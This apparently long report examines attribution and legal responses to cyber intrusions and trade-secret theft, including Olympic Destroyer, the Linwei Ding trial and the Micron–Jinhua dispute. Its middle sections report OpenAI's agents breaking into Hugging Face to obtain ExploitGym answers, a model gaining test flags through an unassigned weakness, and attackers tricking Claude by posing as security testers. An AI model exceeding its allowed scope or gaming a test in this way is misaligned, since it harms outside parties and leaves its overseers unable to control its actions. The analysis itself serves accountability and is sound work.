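Nobody has a good estimate of how common forgery is, because analysts can count only the forgeries they catch. There are a few other known examples. In 2015 a "CyberCaliphate" claiming loyalty to Islamic State took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and investigators later blamed Russian hackers. In 2019 British and US agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had been using Iranian hackers' tools and servers for its own spying. The chance of forgery presumably also depends on the suspect. Lazarus was easy to imitate because it was notorious and analysts had published a great deal about its code.

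Kaspersky's discovery also weakened the other two clues. Whoever forged the Rich header could easily have copied a file name and a way of erasing files. But ruling out North Korea did not identify the culprit, and someone could have planted the similarities to Russian malware too.

### How suspicion moved to Russian military intelligence

The more useful evidence was what a forger would have had to arrange years earlier. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, largely set aside the malware and studied the malicious documents that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg in Wired (2019), Matonis linked them to similar documents sent to Ukrainian organisations, and then through shared servers to a domain name that the FBI had listed in a warning about 2016 intrusions into US state election systems. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged an officer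 of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over those intrusions.

This argument still relies on resemblance, but the resemblance is much harder to fake than a header, which takes minutes to paste in. Someone framing Russia would have needed to control servers connected to the 2016 intrusions or plan the deception two years ahead.

The US government had reached its own conclusion earlier. Two weeks after the ceremony, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed the GRU and believed it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The officials released no evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether they had intercepts, informants or just the same malware as everyone else. Kaspersky was more cautious. In June 2018 it suggested a link to another Russian-speaking group, with only low to moderate confidence. (A Russian company might have reasons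 not to accuse the GRU, but its finding about the header did not depend on trust, because other analysts could examine the same file.)

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of Unit 74455 over a series of attacks that included NotPetya, blackouts in Ukraine and Olympic Destroyer. The indictment accused two of the officers of developing components of Olympic Destroyer, and others of preparing deceptive emails for Olympic targets. It also alleged that the group had imitated Lazarus' code. Britain accused the same unit on the same day and said it had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

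Russia denied involvement, and none of the six has stood trial. The public case against the GRU is strong, mainly because the server trail and the indictment point to the same unit. However, the indictment, which came 32 months after the attack, is an allegation, and it did not explain how prosecutors knew which officer had written which component.

### An intruder with no past

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it detected an intruder in its production systems who had reached some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous system of AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name a suspect. It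 did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

The attack log held more than 17,000 events, and their speed and volume suggested that the attack was automated. But analysts had almost none of the kinds of evidence that Mandiant had used to link intrusions to Unit 61398. The agents did not keep regular working hours, and analysts knew of no earlier break-ins by the same intruder to compare with this one. The agents also worked from short-lived rented machines and widely used public services.

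According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), they did leave one unusual trace, which was code from hacking exercises scattered across the company's systems. The responders struggled to tell this code apart from real malware, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about and ended up rebuilding around a third of the infrastructure.

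That code was a clue to the agents' motive, which was to find the answers to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can hack. The clue would have narrowed the suspects to organisations that run the test, but probably not to one. As seldo pointed out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper that introduced ExploitGym had sixteen authors, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Someone could also have planted exercise code to frame an AI company.

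### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI did not suspect itself at first. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to agents behaving unexpectedly during an ExploitGym run. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

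Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including an unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face while trying to obtain test solutions.

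The hostname alone would have been weak evidence, because an impostor can plant a name. The credentials were much stronger evidence. Before the two companies shared their findings, one had found the credentials among the agents' files and the other had listed them as stolen, so a forger would have needed access to both companies.

Even a perfect match would only have traced the intrusion to OpenAI's computers, which in Herbert Lin's terms is attribution to a machine. Hugging Face could not have told from its side whether an OpenAI employee or a customer had ordered the break-in, or whether a third party had hacked OpenAI and was using its servers. OpenAI's internal logs could settle this, because they tied the actions to particular test runs and showed what task the agents had been given. Hugging Face's reconstruction also relied partly on records from the intruder's side. Schneier (2026),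 in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a machine the agents had used.

The admission is good evidence, since a company has little to gain by falsely confessing to a serious breach, but it is less reliable on the details. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts of the break-in differed materially. How OpenAI found out is also open to dispute. Its first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report partly supports both versions, saying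 that the company learned from its own alert that the agents were misbehaving and from the conversation with Hugging Face whom they had attacked.

An operator also controls how much evidence outsiders can see. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August telling it to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California alleges that OpenAI later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. The state complained that subpoenas had produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI did let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study how the models had behaved, which provides a partial check on its account.

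Such checks will matter more if "the agents did it by themselves" becomes a common explanation. A company or government that ordered a theft could say the same, and a victim with only its own logs would struggle to disprove it.

### Account records as evidence

When hackers use a commercial model, its provider may have the best evidence. The provider can see their instructions, the model's replies, and the details they gave to open and pay for the account. Providers use the same records to detect distillation.

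Anthropic relied on records of this kind for its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It noticed suspicious use of its model Claude in mid-September, then spent about ten days mapping the operation while closing accounts and notifying victims. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

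Those records are unusually good evidence of intent. Mandiant had to infer its intruders' aims from what they took, whereas Anthropic could read the attackers' requests to Claude. It could also see that they had falsely told Claude they worked for a security firm doing legitimate testing. The records also showed Claude's mistakes. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, which a victim would have had trouble making sense of.

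They are weaker evidence of identity, because an account leads to whoever registered it, perhaps with a false name or through a reseller. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but it did not publish its evidence for this, and security researchers criticised it for releasing no technical indicators that they could check. Outsiders have good reason to believe that someone used Claude to hack, since Anthropic was reporting an embarrassing misuse of its own product, but they have to take the link to China largely on trust.

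Account records can also reveal intrusions that nobody else has noticed. After OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own security tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Two of the three had not detected the intrusions, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

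None of this helps if the hackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because there is no provider and only the hackers have records. Hugging Face had to consider that possibility in July. It used an open-weight model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

### The law on an intrusion nobody ordered

The people behind the 2025 campaign chose their targets, so their intent is clear and the difficulty is finding them. Everyone knows whose models broke into Hugging Face, but no person decided to do it, and hacking laws generally assume that a person made that decision.

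The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. No court has decided how to apply the Act to an AI system. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could use a provision on recklessness. OpenAI had turned off safeguards on a model that was good at hacking, given it hacking tasks and left it an indirect connection to the outside world, which might amount to ignoring a known risk.

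The wording of the provision is a problem for this argument. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". The damage can be reckless, but the access must be intentional. The best precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), also involved intentional access. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and disrupted them. He had not meant to disrupt them, but he had meant his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI says it meant its models to attack only test targets. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that running the test was itself intentional access, or that the models' intent counts as the company's. Employers can be liable for what employees do at work, but extending that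 rule to software would be new.

Trade secret law has a similar gap because it also depends on what the acquirer knew or should have known. If the internal datasets contained trade secrets, OpenAI could argue that it did not know until 20 July that its agents had taken them. That argument would hardly cover anything it did with the data afterwards.

Civil claims might be easier, but Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, isn't interested in suing. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued instead, in September 2026. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), the nonprofit's founder decided that somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and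 Nvidia agreed to buy the company. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The nonprofit is suing under California's unfair competition law for a court order against further unauthorised access. It relies on the state's computer crime law and on a newer statute, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Removing that defence may not be enough, because the nonprofit must still show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the computers or caused someone to access them. The newer statute also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the nonprofit has said that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it.

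California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November, using a legal theory that depends less on anyone's intent. He alleges unfair competition, partly because OpenAI had assured the public that its testing was safe, and public nuisance, which concerns conduct that endangers a community. He focuses on how OpenAI ran its tests, and in the complaint he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

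There is some support for that. As seldo notes, the ExploitGym paper came out two months before the breach and reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had captured 210 of the test's "flags", but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect its models to stray from their instructions. Breaking into another company is a much bigger step, but a court might still find it foreseeable. OpenAI has also acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It told CBS News that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

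California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, as well as injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The size of the penalty would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $2,500 if a court treated the whole breach as one violation, but $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recovered actions. As of November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

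British law may have a gap too. Its main hacking statute dates from 1990, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya has asked whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be a separate offence. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break in to convict someone of such an offence.

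## Linwei Ding: a Google insider on trial

A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in January 2026. The two sides barely disputed that Ding had copied Google's files. Google had logs of the uploads, and the FBI found the files in his personal cloud account. They argued about whether the files were trade secrets and whether Ding had meant to help the Chinese government when he copied them. The jury decided that he had meant to, but seven months later the judge ruled that no rational jury could have been sure of his intent.

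### How the files left Google

Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 to study, and Google hired him in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read many of the documents he later took. Ding copied text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the first upload to 21 May 2022, and he continued until May 2023.

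The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. They covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its systems built around GPUs, the graphics chips it buys from another company. They also covered a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors listed seven categories of secrets, none of which consisted of model weights, so the files would not have let anyone run Gemini, Google's AI model. They were closer to the training methods that RAND distinguished from weights, because their value was in building new models.

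Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gave a lower figure than the superseding indictment did a year later. At trial, the prosecution focused on a small subset of the files.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Unique confidential files in Ding's account, according to the 2024 indictment |
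| More than 1,000 files | The same account and dates, according to the 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said he transferred in 2022 and 2023 |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential information containing trade secrets, according to prosecutors after the verdict |
| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors said held trade secrets |

Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported "over 14,000 files", which is probably the number of pages rather than files.

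### Two companies in China

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young AI company in Beijing, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The offer was worth about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the winter of 2022–23 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, and in November he agreed to give one of its affiliates 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. In a document that month, Zhisuan mentioned his experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty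 of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), he also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could do this. He did not tell Google about either company.

The evidence of links to the Chinese state came later. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies encouraging AI development. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the state-sponsored schemes that offer salaries, research funds and other incentives to people who bring expertise from abroad. He wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. A Zhisuan memo dated 14 December listed government agencies and universities among the customers the company hoped to serve.

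### How Google found out

Google noticed Ding only after he changed his method and, on 2 December 2023, uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

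On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the year of uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that it would look as if he was at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

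Google's logs were much more useful for reconstructing the theft than for stopping it. Investigators searched the old logs only after a public appearance by Ding had exposed him.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both crimes, which differ mainly in whom the thief intends to benefit.

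| What prosecutors must prove | Theft (§1832) | Economic espionage (§1831) | Main evidence against Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information was a trade secret | Yes | Yes | The 105 documents; Google's access limits and staff agreements |
| He knowingly took, copied or possessed it without permission | Yes | Yes | Upload logs; the PDFs in his account |
| It related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Yes | No | Google's cloud services |
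| He intended to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner | Yes | No | His plans for Zhisuan |
| He intended or knew that the owner would be injured | Yes | No | His plan to replicate Google's platform |
| He intended or knew that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent would benefit | No | Yes | The talent-programme application; plans to work with state bodies |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years, $250,000 | 15 years, $5 million | |

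An "instrumentality" is roughly an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls, so a state company or public university may qualify. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone used the secrets, although use is central to civil disputes such as xAI's suit against OpenAI.

Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused, holding that the statute requires neither state sponsorship nor disclosure of the secrets, and that the benefit to a government could be strategic or reputational as well as economic, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025) reported. But he required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, rather than China as a country or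 Ding's own business. He called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the government rather than take advantage of an opportunity it offered, but the Zhisuan memo was enough to send the charges to a jury.

At trial the defence argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and the company labelled its confidential material inconsistently. This was a fair challenge, since such wide access makes it harder to call the documents secret. But the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones, and a company of Google's size has to share technical documents widely. Ding's lawyer also told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts.

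The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* quoted an FBI official who called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage. Prosecutors said the evidence showed Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, by helping one develop an AI supercomputer and by working on custom chips.

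### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

The espionage case had a problem with the timing of the evidence. Ding uploaded the secrets between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023. Criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to exist when the person commits the act, so an intent to help those bodies that he formed only after the uploads would generally not be enough.

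Prosecutors tried two ways around this. They first asked the court to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* quotes prosecutor Casey Boome as saying it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could believe Ding had planned months earlier to do what he later did. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap".

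They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he was courting state customers, so if the download was a theft, he would have had the intent when he committed the act. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same information a second time by moving it to another device. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he also told prosecutors they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

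On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had copied the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the order, in which he noted no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it any secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

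Prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the failure of the espionage charges to their never proving it. A thief who works for nobody can still commit economic espionage if, when he takes the secrets, he expects to sell them to a state-owned company.

Prosecutors might have done better to charge later conduct. The statute also punishes possessing a stolen trade secret, and Ding still had the files in late 2023. The indictment did allege possession, but every count ended on 17 April 2023. Prosecutors could also have based a charge on the files he uploaded on 2 December, though the indictment did not identify any of them as trade secrets. A court might have rejected either theory, but neither would have required guessing in 2026 what Ding was thinking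 in 2022.

### A year less a day

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the government's request rested on speculative evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release.

That was more than the advisory federal sentencing guidelines recommended. The guidelines assign points, called levels, to the features of a crime, and the total gives a range of months. NDTV Profit reported that Ding's range was zero to six months, which for a first offender means a total of 8 levels or fewer.

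Theft starts at level 6. The largest increases depend on the victim's financial loss, from 2 extra levels for a loss above $6,500 up to 30 for losses in the hundreds of millions. A range as low as Ding's can include little or no increase for loss. One calculation that fits is 6 levels for the theft, 2 because he intended to send the secrets abroad and 2 for abusing a position of trust, minus 2 for his clean record. Google still had its documents, and the defence maintained that Ding had never used them, so Google's loss would have been hard to calculate, whatever the documents had cost to develop.

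The acquittal also mattered for the sentencing range. Intent to benefit a foreign government adds 4 offense levels and sets a minimum level of 14, so the range would have started at 15 months or higher. Since November 2024, the guidelines have generally excluded conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court.

Chhabria thought the range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. This seems at odds with his August order, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). The copying was methodical, but the plan for using the files was much less so, and Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan was defunct.

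He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution, which can cover some of a victim's investigation costs that the guidelines may not count as loss. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, while other reports put it at $25,000. The sentence being one day short of a year may matter more than the fine, because Ding is a permanent resident, not a citizen, and immigration law makes deportation much harder to avoid after a theft conviction with a sentence of at least one year.

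### Too hard to prove, or a necessary protection?

One reading of the case is that §1831 requires evidence that prosecutors will rarely have against someone who steals for himself. An engineer planning a start-up has no handler giving him instructions, and he may not think about customers until long after he has copied the files. In China, many of the largest potential customers for computing power belong to the state, so a theft can easily end up benefiting the government even if the thief wrote nothing about it at the time.

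The case of Xu Yanjun shows how much easier the proof is when the defendant works for the state. Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 when he travelled there to meet the engineer, who was by then cooperating with the FBI. A jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage, attempted trade secret theft and conspiracy. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years, about 20 times Ding's term, even though the convictions were for attempts and conspiracies and Ding had actually taken the files. (The United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024.)

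But the statute can apply to someone acting for private profit if the buyer is clear from the start. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California consultant, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to firms controlled by the Chinese state. The buyers were harder to prosecute, and in July 2026 prosecutors dropped their charges against one of them, the state-owned Pangang Group (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026).

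Prosecutors can also use the ordinary trade-secret theft statute, as they did against Peter Williams for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, pleaded guilty to one count under the same statute and was sentenced to 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. The files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. Ding's short sentence is therefore due at least as much to the difficulty of valuing what Google lost as to his acquittal on espionage.

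The other reading is that the demand for proof protects people from being treated as foreign agents because of where they were born. Some of the evidence against Ding illustrates the danger. Founders everywhere cite government policy to persuade investors that a market will grow, and doing so does not show that a Chinese founder is working for Beijing. If such a presentation were enough to prove espionage, almost any trade secret theft by someone with a start-up in China could qualify. The memo about state customers was better evidence, though it also concerned sales.

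At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*.

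These worries grew during the China Initiative, a Department of Justice programme against economic espionage and related crimes that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that only about a quarter of the cases it had identified involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many of the other cases concerned academics accused of hiding ties to China. A judge acquitted the first of these academics to stand trial, the engineer Anming Hu, after the jury failed to agree on a verdict (Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021)).

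The prosecution of Haoyang Yu is closer to Ding's. Yu, a US citizen born in China, faced 21 charges over microchip designs belonging to his former employer, Analog Devices. He was convicted on one, for possessing a stolen design. His lawyers argued that companies usually settle such disputes in civil court. The judge, William Young, agreed that there had been "implicit bias" and said it was hard to say that Yu's ethnicity "was not a factor", but he refused to dismiss the case. According to the Lexington Observer, prosecutors asked for 27 months, arguing that Yu had stolen designs worth millions of dollars. Young sentenced him to six months and objected that their request took account of conduct of which Yu had been acquitted.

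Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's national security division, answered the general criticism when he ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven its decisions, but conceded that grouping cases under one country's name had fed a harmful perception of bias. He said the department would keep prosecuting economic espionage by China, which it regarded as a real and growing threat.

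A high proportion of Chinese defendants does not by itself prove bias, since the Chinese state pursues foreign technology and investigators will find more cases where they look harder. But the intent requirement is a weak safeguard against biased selection because it comes into play at trial, and by the time Yu was sentenced he had lost two jobs and spent more than three years as a defendant. It does protect defendants against a false label and a longer sentence. Given the dates that prosecutors chose, Chhabria's acquittal looks right. Neither the difficulty of proving intent nor the risk of bias is a good reason to use evidence from one autumn in place of evidence from the previous year.

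### Appeals and sanctions

Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Department of Justice is seeking to reinstate the espionage convictions. Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal because the Constitution bars trying someone twice for the same offence. They can appeal this one because the jury had already convicted Ding, so reversing the acquittal would restore the verdict without a second trial. The appeals court will view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and decide afresh whether any rational juror could have found the required intent.

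On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant trade secret theft, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). This ground for sanctions applies whether or not the Chinese government gained anything. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

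MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026)). The denial is hard to reconcile with the indictment, unless MiraclePlus means that an affiliate signed the agreement or that the money never arrived.

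## Micron and Fujian Jinhua: every remedy in one dispute

US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding but not the companies that stood to gain from his files, whereas in an earlier dispute over memory chips they charged two companies and three engineers. Micron, the only American maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers and phones), accused the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC of taking its designs and passing them to Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company set up in China to make DRAM. Between 2017 and 2024, the companies and their governments tried nearly every remedy, so the case shows what each one achieved and how long it took.

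| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July–September 2015 | Stephen Chen, president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, resigns and joins UMC |
| November 2015 | J.T. Ho, an engineer at the subsidiary, joins UMC |
| January 2016 | UMC agrees to develop DRAM for Jinhua |
| April 2016 | Kenny Wang, another engineer at the subsidiary, joins UMC |
| February 2017 | Taiwanese investigators search UMC's offices; Chen becomes president of Jinhua |
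| September 2017 | Taiwanese prosecutors charge UMC, Ho, Wang and a UMC executive, Rong Le-tien |
| December 2017 | Micron sues UMC and Jinhua in California |
| January 2018 | UMC and Jinhua sue Micron in China for patent infringement |
| 3 July 2018 | A court in Fuzhou, China, bars Micron from selling 26 products there |
| 27 September 2018 | A US grand jury secretly indicts UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang |
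| 30 October 2018 | Jinhua's Entity List designation takes effect |
| 1 November 2018 | The US unseals the indictment and files its own civil suit |
| Early 2019 | Jinhua runs short of materials and prepares to stop production by March |
| 12 June 2020 | A Taiwanese court convicts UMC and its three employees |
| 28 October 2020 | UMC pleads guilty in the US and agrees to pay $60 million |
| 26 November 2021 | Micron and UMC settle |
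| 27 January 2022 | A Taiwanese appeal court cuts the penalties and acquits Rong |
| May 2023 | China bars Micron's chips from critical infrastructure |
| December 2023 | Micron and Jinhua settle |
| 27 February 2024 | A US judge acquits Jinhua |

### How the designs reached UMC

UMC made logic chips to other companies' designs and had no advanced DRAM technology, but it agreed to develop some for Jinhua under a contract that Chen helped negotiate. Jinhua would provide $300 million for equipment and pay UMC $400 million as the work progressed, and the two companies would jointly own the results, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2018). The Chinese state had put $5.65 billion into Jinhua.

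Wang told Micron that he was leaving to work in his family's business and signed a declaration that he had kept no documents. Prosecutors alleged that in his last weeks he had downloaded more than 900 confidential files and run a deletion program on his laptop to hide the downloads.

UMC later admitted much of what happened next. Its IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were off the company network so that staff could use Micron's files without the IT department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules, which set the minimum size and spacing of a chip's features. When the Taiwanese authorities arrived, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide notes, USB drives, a phone and a laptop, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*.

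Micron had such direct evidence of use because Taiwanese investigators could search UMC's offices. No one could search Jinhua's plant in China, and the evidence of use there was thinner. Chen, who had run production of 25-nanometre DRAM at Micron, had told a recruiting fair in California that UMC had transferred its 25-nanometre DRAM to Jinhua. UMC and Jinhua also held joint patents that, according to prosecutors, contained Micron's secrets. But Jinhua was UMC's customer, and could have received the technology without knowing that it was stolen.

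### What the courts achieved

The Taiwanese prosecution took nearly three years to reach a verdict. The court sentenced the three employees to 4.5 to 6.5 years and fined UMC NT$100 million, or about $3.4 million, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. UMC denied breaking the law but pleaded guilty in San Francisco four months later.

The Taiwanese appeal court greatly reduced the sentences. By then UMC had settled with Micron, and Ho and Wang had pleaded guilty. The court gave Ho one year and Wang six months, both on probation, with some community service, according to the law firm TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). It cut UMC's fine to NT$20 million (about $720,000), which UMC would not have to pay if it obeyed the law for two years. A suspended fine of that size is a weak deterrent to a company with a $400 million development contract.

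The US plea cost UMC far more. Its $60 million fine was the second largest in a criminal trade secret case, but far below the maximum of more than $20 billion per company that prosecutors had originally announced. (US law allows a fine of up to three times the value of the stolen secrets, which the government had put at up to $8.7 billion.) Prosecutors dropped the espionage and conspiracy charges in return for UMC's help against Jinhua. They never got the three engineers into court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

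Micron's own lawsuit never produced a verdict. UMC settled after almost four years with a one-time payment of an undisclosed amount, according to TIPLO's *Micron and UMC announced global settlement of trade secret theft dispute* (2021). Jinhua and Micron dropped their claims against each other two years later, without disclosing the terms.

### How the Entity List works

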